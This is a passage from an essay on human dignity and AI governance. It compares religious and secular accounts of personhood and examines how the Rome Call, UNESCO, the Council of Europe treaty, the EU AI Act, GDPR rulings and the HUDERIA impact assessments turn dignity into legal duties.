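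*AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026) considers a harder case, in which software analyses brain signals from unresponsive patients. It argues that the Qur'an places the soul beyond human determination, so no measurement can settle ultimate questions about personhood, including whether the soul has left. On this view, a scan can still inform a ruling about treatment. The paper recommends that Islamic scholarly bodies set up permanent committees of technical advisers, because much of those bodies' writing on brain death relies on outdated medical criteria.

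Secular humanists agreed on their own position in July 2025, in Humanists International's *Luxembourg Declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025). They based its ten principles on reason, evidence and shared humanity. They want humans to keep control of decisions that deeply affect people's lives, and they believe AI's ultimate value lies in its contribution to human happiness. Humanists UK's *UK Government urged to adopt humanist AI principles* (2026) welcomes Leo's concerns about AI and points out that humanists published their own framework a year earlier.

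The humanists' account of where human worth comes from is thinner than the rest. In Humanists International's *Regulating AI for public health and well-being* (2026), a speech at the European Parliament, Liam Whitton argued that AI can simulate empathy but never embody it, because evolution made love and care part of human nature. Leo would accept that AI can only simulate empathy. But evolution also gave people a tendency to hate strangers, so it can explain compassion without showing why compassion should prevail over hatred.

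Some secular groups don't rely on any theory of the person. The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism (2019), written by computer scientists and other scholars, insists that humans must keep making the decisions that could affect human rights. On that demand, at least, these groups and the humanists are close to the pope. All of them would want the woman who fled a violent partner to be able to ask a human being to review her housing score.

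### Dignity from the start, or personhood through relationships

Lo Chung-Shu, a Chinese philosopher who answered UNESCO's survey, wrote that the basic idea in Chinese ethics was doing one's duty to one's neighbour rather than claiming rights. Early translators of Western political thought struggled to find a Chinese word for "rights" and eventually adopted a term that literally means "power and interest". Lo also described a very old right to overthrow tyrants, so he was not defending obedience. The Indian political scientist S. V. Puntambekar sent UNESCO a Hindu list of five freedoms, including freedom from want and from exploitation, and paired it with five virtues because he thought freedoms without virtues would lead to chaos.

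The philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont developed the Chinese emphasis into what they call Confucian role ethics. On their view, a person consists of her roles, such as daughter, neighbour or teacher, rather than being an individual who happens to have them. She becomes more fully human by living those roles well. A Confucian of this kind would ask whether a care robot helps a son look after his mother or lets him stop visiting her.

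People who appeal to *ubuntu* often sum it up as "a person is a person through other persons." In "From Rationality to Relationality" (2020), the technologist Sabelo Mhlambi argued that Western thinkers had mistakenly treated rationality as what makes someone a person, and that AI had inherited the mistake. He judged AI systems by how they affect relationships, and objected that they shut out marginalised communities and concentrate power and wealth. Getting each user's consent to data collection would not answer that objection.

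The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that people acquire personhood over time, by taking up their obligations in a community, and that they can fail at it. On his view, a newborn is not yet a person in the full sense. Leo takes the opposite view of dignity. According to the Catholic magazine Omnes, he calls it a gift that "precedes and exceeds" the person who has it.

Menkiti's account, like others that treat personhood as conferred, might let a community deny it to a dissident or a disabled child. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye replied that human beings are persons before any community judges them, though they need a community to flourish. South African judges took a similar view in 1995, when they invoked *ubuntu* in abolishing the death penalty and so protected murderers, who had failed gravely in their relationships with others. Mencius, the Confucian philosopher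 of the fourth century BC, likewise taught that everyone has something honourable within them that no lord conferred.

Catholics also understand the person partly through relationships. Leo's letter describes the person as the image of a God who is himself a communion of persons. Church Life Journal's *Maritain's Postwar Compromise of Natural Law* criticises Maritain for basing rights on the person as "master of himself", arguing that this puts the individual before relationships.

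So part of the dispute is about words, since what Menkiti calls personhood resembles what the Vatican calls moral dignity, which people can also lose. But the two accounts still differ over anyone, or anything, at the edge of the community. If relationships make persons, a machine that had lived with a family for 40 years might have some claim to be one, whereas on the Catholic account it would have none. Rawls's theory faces the problem too, because it counts people as persons if they have a sense of justice and can pursue an idea of the good life. *Artificial Persons* argues that an AI system with both powers would raise the question of its own personhood, even if Rawls had meant to exclude machines.

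### Where the agreement ends

In paragraphs 55 and 165 of *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo draws conclusions about abortion, euthanasia and the family that many people who affirm human dignity reject. Many humanists campaign for legal abortion and assisted dying in the name of dignity.

Jews and Catholics both hold that human beings bear God's image, but their traditions disagree about what dignity requires. The Mishnah permits doctors to destroy a foetus to save a woman in labour, because her life comes first until most of the child has been born. The Catholic Church forbids this. Sharing a legal text doesn't remove disagreement either. Germany's Constitutional Court relied partly on the constitution's dignity clause in 1975, when it struck down a law allowing abortion in the first twelve weeks, and again in 2020, when it recognised a right to choose one's own death, with help from others.

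AI is reopening these disputes in fertility clinics, some of which use it to rank embryos. Suppose a couple has eight embryos and the program picks the one most likely to become a healthy child. The Catholic Church regards every embryo as a human being with full dignity, so it would object to discarding the other seven however accurate the program was. Many rabbis and Muslim jurists give an early embryo a lower status and allow couples to screen for serious disease. A humanist would probably ask whether the predictions are accurate and whether the parents are free to ignore them. All of them could support a law against exaggerated advertising, but they could not agree on whether the clinic should rank embryos at all.

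Simulations of the dead divide people differently. Companies in China already sell families talking avatars of dead relatives. Someone who thinks that dignity belongs to each individual will ask whether the dead person consented. Someone who thinks that people's roles make them who they are, as a Confucian might, may give the children as much right to decide as their parent had, and may see the avatar as a way for them to keep fulfilling their duties to that parent. But a Confucian could also find the avatar repulsive. Mencius reports that Confucius condemned whoever first made human figures to bury with the dead, because the figures looked like people.

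### Whether agreement on practice is enough

Elinor Gardner, in *Nature and Rights*, argues that Maritain misunderstood what governments had agreed to. He thought they shared practical conclusions, but she thinks a list of rights consists of abstract principles. A doctor can follow the rule "Do not experiment on unwilling patients", but it is unclear whether a ban on "degrading treatment" covers tear gas or smacking a child. The Declaration also promises children an education in tolerance while giving parents the prior right to choose their schooling, without explaining what should happen when the parents are intolerant. Gardner concludes that nobody can rank such rights without some view of human nature, and that agreement on the words hides this and discourages people from seeking deeper agreement.

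Gardner is right about the words. Leibo and colleagues call dignity a "debate stopper" because people use it to rule out any excuse for treating someone as a mere means. That works when everyone agrees on who counts as someone, but it can't settle the abortion debate, where both sides appeal to dignity. Gardner's own example of the unwilling patients suggests agreeing on narrower rules instead. Catholics, Muslims and humanists can all support giving rejected housing applicants written reasons, and the city can adopt that rule without asking why they support it.

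Narrow rules, however, don't cover new kinds of cases. Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos, and laws written for fertility clinics often don't settle how they may be used. Lawmakers then have to return to their reasons for protecting embryos, and find that those reasons always differed. AI will keep producing unforeseen cases, so people will constantly have to renegotiate what they agree on in practice.

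In paragraph 56, Leo also warns that the protection of human rights could remain merely a formal declaration, and that rights without agreed foundations may not last. History only partly supports him. The Church taught for centuries that every human being bears God's image, but that firm foundation did not protect people from enslavement. In the same letter, Leo admits that the papacy long tolerated or legitimised forms of it, and he asks forgiveness.

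His warning is more convincing when a right becomes expensive to uphold, because each supporter then needs a reason of their own, though not the same reason. If a government could save a great deal of money by letting software refuse benefits without appeal, a minister who supported appeals only because other countries did would have little reason to keep supporting them. A Catholic who thinks the claimants bear God's image would have a reason, and so would a humanist who thinks nobody should be powerless before a machine.

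## How laws, treaties and declarations turn dignity into duties

Good reasons for allowing appeals help a claimant only if some rule gives her the right to appeal. Since 2020, churches, companies and governments have named human dignity in documents on AI that range from a voluntary pledge to a law with fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide sales. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most regulators have published ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the European Union (EU) chose binding rules. But governments can make even a binding promise so general that nobody could tell whether they had broken it.

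### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics institute, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics on 28 February 2020. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation minister signed it the same day. The text borrows the Universal Declaration's opening words on equal dignity and sets out six principles:

- transparency: AI systems must be explainable;
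- inclusion: everyone should be able to benefit from AI and develop their abilities;
- responsibility: people who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly;
- impartiality: nobody should build or use AI in a biased way, "thus safeguarding fairness and human dignity";
- reliability: systems must work dependably;
- security and privacy: systems must be secure and respect users' privacy.

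Of the six principles in the Rome Call for AI Ethics, only impartiality mentions dignity, and it covers little of what dignity requires. Housing software that refused every applicant an explanation would be impartial but would still fail to respect their dignity. The Rome Call partly addresses this by proposing a "duty of explanation", which would cover a system's purpose as well as its criteria.

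Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in January 2023, Cisco signed in April 2024, and Buddhist, Hindu and other religious leaders signed at a meeting in Hiroshima that July. No one checks whether signers keep their commitments, and it is hard to show that signing changed what any company did. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software in June 2020, less than four months after it signed. But its chief executive announced the decision in a letter about racial justice, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and cited IBM's own principles.

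### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. They based it on the "inviolable and inherent dignity of every human" and agreed that people who deal with AI systems should never be objectified, a rule close to the German object formula. They used "flourishing" for ecosystems and "well-being" for people.

Some of the duties are definite. Governments should not use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating people's general conduct and then treating them better or worse for it). As a rule, they should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI systems. They should also make sure people can find out when an AI system has informed a decision about them and ask for a review.

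A UNESCO recommendation is less binding than a treaty. Member states have to put it before their own authorities and report on what they have done, but no court can order them to comply. China joined in adopting the 2021 Recommendation while its police were running a mass surveillance system in Xinjiang. The United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021, rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. The Recommendation has been more useful to governments that wanted help. Dozens of them have completed UNESCO's questionnaire on how ready their laws and institutions are for AI.

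### The Council of Europe's treaty

In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty, which lawyers call the Framework Convention, is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law where people use AI. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that the treaty covers AI systems from design to decommissioning and that countries outside Europe may join.

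In one sentence, Article 7 requires each party to adopt or keep "measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy" in activities involving AI systems. The official commentary adds that such activities should not dehumanise people or reduce them to "mere data points". Neither text specifies the measures, so a government could plausibly comply by passing a strict law on automated decisions or by pointing to a clause already in its constitution.

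Other articles also require that, where an AI system can significantly affect someone's human rights, the government ensure that person gets enough information to contest a decision that officials made with the system or based substantially on it. The government must also provide a way to complain, require risk and impact assessments, and set up an oversight body. No international court enforces these duties. The parties are supposed to report to one another at a regular conference. Governments may exempt activities that protect national security, and the treaty doesn't cover national defence.

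The parties also disagreed about companies. They must apply the treaty to public authorities and to firms acting for them, but for other private firms they may apply it directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply it directly and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the treaty's entry in the Dutch government's database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU declared that it would meet its obligations on private firms through its AI Act.

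The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). By late October the Overheid.nl database listed 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and the United States, but only one ratification, the EU's. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU isn't a member, so at least three of the next four must come from countries that are. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. If four governments had ratified on the last day of 2026, it would have bound them from 1 April 2027. Until the treaty takes effect, Article 7 is in practice little stronger than the UNESCO text, even though that text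 is legally a recommendation.

### South Korea's AI law

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, states in its first article that it aims to protect people's rights and dignity, improve their quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness. Catholics would object to treating competitiveness as equal to the other aims.

Under the Act, people affected by an AI system should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind its result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring, lending and deciding who qualifies for public services, must manage risks, plan how they will explain results and keep a human in charge of the system. The science ministry can investigate and order corrections.

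The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. A large company could easily pay the maximum every week. The Act may still work, because Korean firms usually take a ministry's orders seriously and public embarrassment hurts them more than the fine would, but its dignity clause relies more on firms' willingness to comply than on the penalty.

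### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few practices, and regulates "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Its first article promotes "human-centric" AI. Lawmakers wrote in the recitals, which introduce the articles and give the reasons for them, that AI should be a tool for people, with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being. They also warned that social scoring may violate the right to dignity.

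Courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but nobody can sue under a recital alone. So a company doesn't break the law by selling an AI companion that leaves its users worse off, unless it breaks one of the articles. The definite duties mostly concern safety and rights, and well-being is mainly an aspiration.

The strictest duties are in Article 5. The European Commission's *AI Act* page counts nine prohibited practices:

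- harmful manipulation and deception;
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability;
- social scoring;
- predicting that an individual will commit a crime, when the prediction rests only on profiling;
- collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases;
- reading emotions at work or in schools;
- sorting people by their bodies or faces to infer protected characteristics such as religion;
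- live facial recognition by police in public places;
- making sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

The ban on crime prediction is the purest application of dignity. Lawmakers reasoned that people should always be judged on what they actually do, which would still be true if the predictions were excellent. The ban on reading emotions rests partly on dignity and partly on lawmakers' doubt that the technology works, which better technology would remove. Police may still use live facial recognition for some purposes, such as looking for a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. A German court that found a violation of dignity could not allow such exceptions, so lawmakers must have been weighing privacy against safety here rather than applying an absolute limit.

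Companies that break Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The ban on "nudification"

The European Union added the prohibition on sexual images in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The prohibition took effect on 2 December. Lawmakers were responding to apps that turn an ordinary photograph of a woman into a realistic nude, and they named the victims' human dignity as one of the things at stake.

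They then had to make the principle specific enough for an engineer to apply. A company may not sell a system that it intends for this purpose. It also may not sell a general image generator if such pictures are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the generator lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These could include removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. A user breaks the ban only by making such material on purpose. The ban doesn't cover cartoons or changes to an existing intimate picture that expose nothing more, such as a new background.

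The European Union treated adults and children differently, which fits the two uses of dignity that Beyleveld and Brownsword described. An adult may consent to a nude image of herself, so the ban protects her power to decide. Nobody can consent to child sexual abuse material, and the ban covers wholly synthetic pictures. Lawmakers justified this partly by the risk of making abuse seem normal, which resembles the Bonn police's argument against "playing at killing". The argument is much more persuasive here, since synthetic images can help abusers groom real children, but it still concerns effects as well as the dignity of the person in the picture.

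### The delay

The 2026 amendments also postponed many of the Act's other duties. The European Parliament's research service gives the current timetable in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which it updated in October 2026:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, with enforcement |
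| 2 December 2026 | The ban on sexual images |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

Lawmakers blamed the delay mainly on a lack of technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply. The European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. National authorities were also set up late. The amendments appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

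Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", because the European Union delayed the requirements without easing them. People affected by these systems have the opposite complaint. The EU insisted that it was not reducing the level of protection, but a jobseeker whom a program rejects in 2027 has less protection than the original law promised her. Both complaints can be fair. Companies can comply without official standards, which only give them a legal presumption of compliance, but without the delay small firms would have had to guess how to comply.

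The amendments weakened one duty outright. The original Act required every organisation that provides or uses AI to ensure that its staff understood the technology well enough. Now organisations only have to "take measures to support" that understanding. The original duty may have mattered most to the housing officer who signs off a score every 18 seconds.

Enforcement is also split between the EU and national authorities. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group developed both. National authorities supervise most other cases, such as a city using software that someone else developed.

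### From dignity to a right to an explanation

Europe's rules on automated decisions are the best place to see how much of a legal duty comes from dignity and how much lawmakers and judges had to add. In paragraphs 102 to 105 and 164 of *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo XIV objects to reducing people to profiles. He concludes that they must be able to understand and contest decisions about credit, jobs and services, and that human beings must supervise those decisions. European law reaches a similar place by these steps:

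| Step | Does it follow from dignity? |
|---|---|
| Nobody may treat a person as a mere object. | Yes, this is what dignity means. |
| Nobody may settle an important matter in her life from a profile alone. | Mostly, if people are beings who can give and receive reasons. |
| She must be able to understand and contest decisions on credit, jobs and services. | Only with the premise that these decisions matter greatly and that whoever makes them has power over her. |
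| A human being must supervise them. | Only with the premise that software can't properly hear her reasons or answer for the result. |
| She may refuse fully automated decisions, with three exceptions (GDPR, Article 22). | The right does, given the earlier premises. The exceptions are a compromise. |
| A credit score can itself be such a decision (*SCHUFA*). | Only with a factual premise, that banks tend to follow the score. |
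| The explanation must be intelligible, but a court may protect trade secrets (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). | The first half does, since she can't contest what she can't understand. The second half protects a different interest. |
| She may get an explanation even if a human made the final decision (AI Act, Article 86). | Partly. Lawmakers chose which uses count as high-risk. |

Courts applied the principle of dignity to profiling long before AI. In 1969 Germany's Constitutional Court considered a household survey that included questions about holidays. The judges wrote that the state would violate dignity if it forcibly catalogued someone's whole personality, treating him as a thing to be inventoried. But they allowed the holiday questions. So collecting data or making statistical predictions doesn't in itself violate dignity. Car insurers, for example, charge 19-year-olds more than 50-year-olds,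 and few people think this degrades the young.

The wrong must lie in treating the profile as if it were the person, so that nothing she says can affect the decision. The European Commission made much the same point in 1990, when it first proposed a right against automated decisions. It warned that powerful institutions could base decisions on a person's "data shadow" and deprive her of any influence over the result. The woman who moved five times to escape a violent partner could answer the prediction that she will leave early by explaining those moves, but a system that gives her no chance to explain can't take her reasons into account.

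Banks, employers and housing offices owe people reasons for their decisions because people depend on them for things they can hardly live without, and usually can't bargain. This duty doesn't extend to every decision that affects someone else. A man who turns down a second date owes no explanation, even if the decision matters a good deal to the other person. The argument rests on a premise about power, which a libertarian might reject for private banks on the ground that a lender may refuse to lend its own money for any reason.

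Human supervision is the duty that most needs premises beyond dignity itself. Leo's reason for it is that AI systems have no conscience or understanding. A sceptic can reply that an AI system may soon listen to an applicant's story more patiently than a tired officer, and correct her score more reliably. The system may then serve her better if she wants her reasons to affect the decision, but she needs a person if she wants someone who can be ashamed of a bad decision or lose a job over it. Dignity supports her demand for such a person, but lawmakers could meet it by making a named official answerable for the system, without requiring an official to review every file.

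The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

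These exceptions show that Article 22 isn't a direct statement of dignity. The family sleeping in a car would consent to almost anything, so anyone who bases the right on dignity has reason to distrust the consent exception. The word "solely" has caused more trouble, because a company could put a clerk at the end of an automated process and claim that a human made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice closed part of that gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had given someone a low score, and their bank then refused them a loan. SCHUFA would explain its method only in outline and called the weightings a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decision because it only gave the bank a number. The bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the number, so the applicant couldn't get a proper explanation from either. The judges held that calculating the score is itself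 an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In 2025 SCHUFA announced a simpler score, based on twelve criteria, that people can calculate themselves.

On this reasoning, the software company that ranks the city's housing applicants could be making the decision, no matter who signs the letter. A court would have to look at what the caseworkers actually do. They are making the decisions if they overturn a third of the rankings, but if they overturn only one in a thousand, the software's rankings determine who gets housing.

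In February 2025, the court ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of which personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be.

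Suppose the city told the applicant that with two recent moves instead of five, she would have ranked 240th instead of 2,900th and got one of the 300 flats. She would then know what to contest. She could produce a police report and argue that those moves don't predict how she would behave as a tenant once she was safe. But the explanation wouldn't oblige the city to agree with her, or to change the rule even if it were unjust.

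The judges also held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The German constitution forbids weighing dignity against a company's interests. So the right to an explanation, which can be partly limited, must be a means of protecting dignity rather than part of dignity itself. This seems right to me, since a person can be treated with respect without seeing every line of code.

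Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. People have this right if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so the right applies even if a clerk makes the final decision. But it covers only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and it doesn't apply where other EU law already gives the same right. The list includes public benefits and services, and lawmakers mentioned housing assistance in the recitals. The rules for those systems don't apply until December 2027, so anyone who wants an explanation before then will probably have to rely on the GDPR.

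The AI Act leaves the GDPR's protections in place, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that would, among other things, make it easier for companies to argue that an automated decision is necessary for a contract. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the GDPR proposals after the AI amendments had become law.

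### The Vatican's rules for itself

The Church has also had to decide how to use AI in its own offices. The pope heads both the Vatican City State, which has fewer than a thousand residents, and the Holy See, the central government of the Church. The state's lawmaking commission issued AI guidelines in December 2024, under Pope Francis, and they took effect on 1 January 2025.

The Vatican's guidelines forbid uses of AI that discriminate, manipulate people in harmful ways, exclude people with disabilities or violate human dignity. Court staff may use AI to organise work and do research, but only a judge may interpret the law. Medical staff keep the final decision about a patient. A five-member commission of officials monitors how the state uses AI and reports twice a year. The guidelines also ban uses that conflict with the pope's mission or the integrity of the Church. That clause protects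 an institution, and an employee who used AI to look for financial misconduct might worry about how his superiors would interpret it.

None of this applies to the Church's central departments or its dioceses. In May 2026, a few days before the Vatican published *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo XIV approved a separate commission on AI for the Holy See. According to Catholic Culture's *Vatican AI commission holds 1st meeting*, the commission first met on 17 June and agreed that it would coordinate AI use within the Holy See and be a point of reference for the many initiatives elsewhere.

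The coordinator of the Vatican's AI commission, Cardinal Michael Czerny, admitted in December that "we are just getting started", InfoVaticana reports in *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026). Four Vatican departments and three papal academies are members. The Secretariat of State, the Secretariat for the Economy and the government of the Vatican City State, which run the Church's diplomacy, finances and territory, attend only as observers. The commission meets about once a month and is drafting guidelines for the Holy See, which it also hopes to offer to local churches.

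A Catholic hospital choosing diagnostic software has a long letter on human dignity from the pope but no detailed rules from his commission. The lack of rules after six months is understandable, since the EU took three years to agree on the AI Act. But all the commission's members come from inside the Vatican, and nobody has announced an outside body to check how the Holy See follows its own guidelines.

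### The institutions that Leo XIV asked for

Leo made his appeal for international institutions on 30 October 2026, at a Vatican meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life organised with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, took part. The pope told them that people already know many of the right principles but lack institutions to apply them.

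News reports quoted Leo XIV as calling this the "most urgent" challenge, but the Italian text reads "perhaps the most urgent" (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and get "appropriate remedies for any harm caused", in the translation the Associated Press used.

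Leo also opposed giving AI systems legal personhood, because people who suffer harm might then have to deal with a "faceless entity". Leibo and colleagues had proposed a form of legal personhood to give victims something to sue when an AI system has outlived its owner. The two positions are compatible if the law makes a system's funds available to victims without letting any living owner or developer use the system to escape liability. Businesspeople have often used shell companies to do this, which gives some support to Leo's worry.

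These documents mostly support Leo on institutions. By 2021, companies, religious leaders and 193 governments had agreed that AI should respect dignity and that people should be able to get an explanation. The rights that a rejected applicant can use come from the one place with courts and regulators to apply them. But he makes the principles sound more finished than they are. A court that could enforce Article 7 of the Council of Europe's treaty would still have to decide what "respect human dignity" requires, as the judges in *SCHUFA* had to decide what counts as a decision.

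The gap is widest for the people he warned may be "reduced to a mere data point", those whose names are on a target list or in a border control database. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's treaty also excludes defence. Someone on a target list can't find out that the list exists, let alone demand an explanation, as a person refused a phone contract in Vienna can.

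Leo's own government, the Holy See, could take the small step of signing the Council of Europe's treaty. It helped to negotiate the treaty and is entitled to sign it, but in late October it was not among the 21 signatories.

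## Assessing and measuring the effects of AI on dignity and flourishing

The Council of Europe's treaty requires governments to assess the risks of AI systems but lets them choose the method. The organization's AI committee has written an optional method for governments and companies called HUDERIA, which assesses the risks and impacts of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) treats harm as coming from a system's surroundings as well as its code, so the same software can be safe in one office and dangerous in another.

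### HUDERIA applied to a welfare-fraud system

Suppose a city pays welfare to 40,000 people, and 800 of them are cheating. (The figures are invented.) A company offers software that learns from old investigations and flags 2,000 claims a year. Officials stop paying anyone it flags until they have investigated, which takes six weeks. The software catches 400 cheats and flags 1,600 honest people. The company can truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy, since the software is right about 38,000 of the 40,000 claims, but four out of five people it flags have done nothing wrong.

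HUDERIA begins with the context. The city's team writes down what the software is for, what data it uses and whom it could affect, and then looks for risk factors in the setting, the design and the way staff will use it. The setting is a risk factor because people on welfare can't get their benefits anywhere else. The design is one because the old files record only the fraud that officials looked for, so if they mostly investigated single mothers, the software will learn to flag single mothers. For staff use, HUDERIA warns of "illusory" oversight, where a person nominally supervises a task that the system in fact carries out.

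The team then goes through 17 areas of concern. The first covers physical and mental integrity and human dignity, and its examples of risk include AI's potential to "dehumanise and objectify individuals". Next, the team uses HUDERIA's "zero questions" to help decide whether to continue. These include whether an existing method would solve the problem better, whether the data are good enough, and whether the city has the staff to run the system safely. Many overpayments are honest mistakes, so a text message reminding people to report a change in income might save more than the software, in which case the assessment can end there.

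If the project continues, the team may consult the people it affects. HUDERIA asks team members to consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. Salaried officials may consider six weeks without payment an inconvenience until a claimant explains that she would miss two rent payments and borrow from a loan shark. The team should try especially hard to hear from the people most at risk and with the least say, which might mean holding evening meetings with childcare.

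It then rates each possible harm by its scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility (how far the city could remedy it) and probability.

| Possible harm | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants lose their income during an investigation | High | 1,600 people a year | Partial: back pay doesn't undo an eviction | Near certain |
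| Single mothers come under suspicion more often than others | High | All 6,000 single mothers on welfare | Low | Likely |
| Claimants lose payments without hearing why or being able to answer | High | 2,000 people a year | Low | Certain |
| People in need stop claiming out of fear | Medium | Unknown | Partial | Possible |

It is easy to overestimate how reversible a harm is. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the scandal brought down the government in January 2021. Courts placed more than a thousand of the families' children in care, though nobody knows how many of those placements the accusations caused. The state has since paid compensation, but this cannot restore the time those children spent away from their parents.

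The last element is a plan. Under HUDERIA, the first choice is to avoid a harm, followed by reducing it, restoring people to their earlier position, and compensating them. The city could avoid the first harm in the table by continuing to pay people while it investigates. It could also tell each person why the software flagged their claim and give them two weeks to reply. It should correct the files of people it has cleared, because a record of suspicion can set off another investigation. The city then repeats the assessment at intervals, since the claimants and the software will change.

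HUDERIA's procedure is sensible, and a conscientious team would probably learn a lot from it. But it leaves the choice of method, including how to combine the ratings, to the authority or the project team, so the people who want the software may be the ones who decide that a harm is "medium". *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) similarly warns that impact assessments "are not neutral measuring instruments". The assessment will also leave out shame if nobody on the team thinks of it as an impact.

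### The European Union's form and UNESCO's

The EU's version would be mandatory for the city. *Article 27* of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, and private firms that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use most kinds of high-risk AI. Firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must do one too. All of them must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how people will supervise it, and what they will do if things go wrong.

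The duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment starts on 2 December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, organisations will fill in a standard questionnaire and send the results to the authority that supervises the market. The public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027.

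Article 27 is less demanding than HUDERIA in two ways. It doesn't require the city to talk to any claimants, and it doesn't set a level of risk at which the city must stop. Officials could therefore report a grave danger and carry on, unless another law prevented them.

In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, the lawyer Mantelero (2026) sets out a more demanding method for researchers who apply for EU funding, though his advice is not official EU guidance. Rijo (2026) explains in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that researchers rate the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, and may not turn the ratings into numbers or average them. A low risk to privacy therefore can't offset a very high risk to equal treatment. Mantelero also criticises the data protection assessments that European organisations already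 carry out. In theory these cover every right, but in practice assessors justify their decisions in terms of data protection and give the other rights little attention.

UNESCO published its ethical impact assessment in 2023, mainly for governments that buy AI. Officials first ask whether the problem needs AI, then work through the principles of UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation, such as fairness, human oversight and sustainability. The assessment covers the environment more fully than the EU's form. Officials can use it before they sign a contract, when they still have some power over the supplier. It is voluntary unless a government makes it compulsory.

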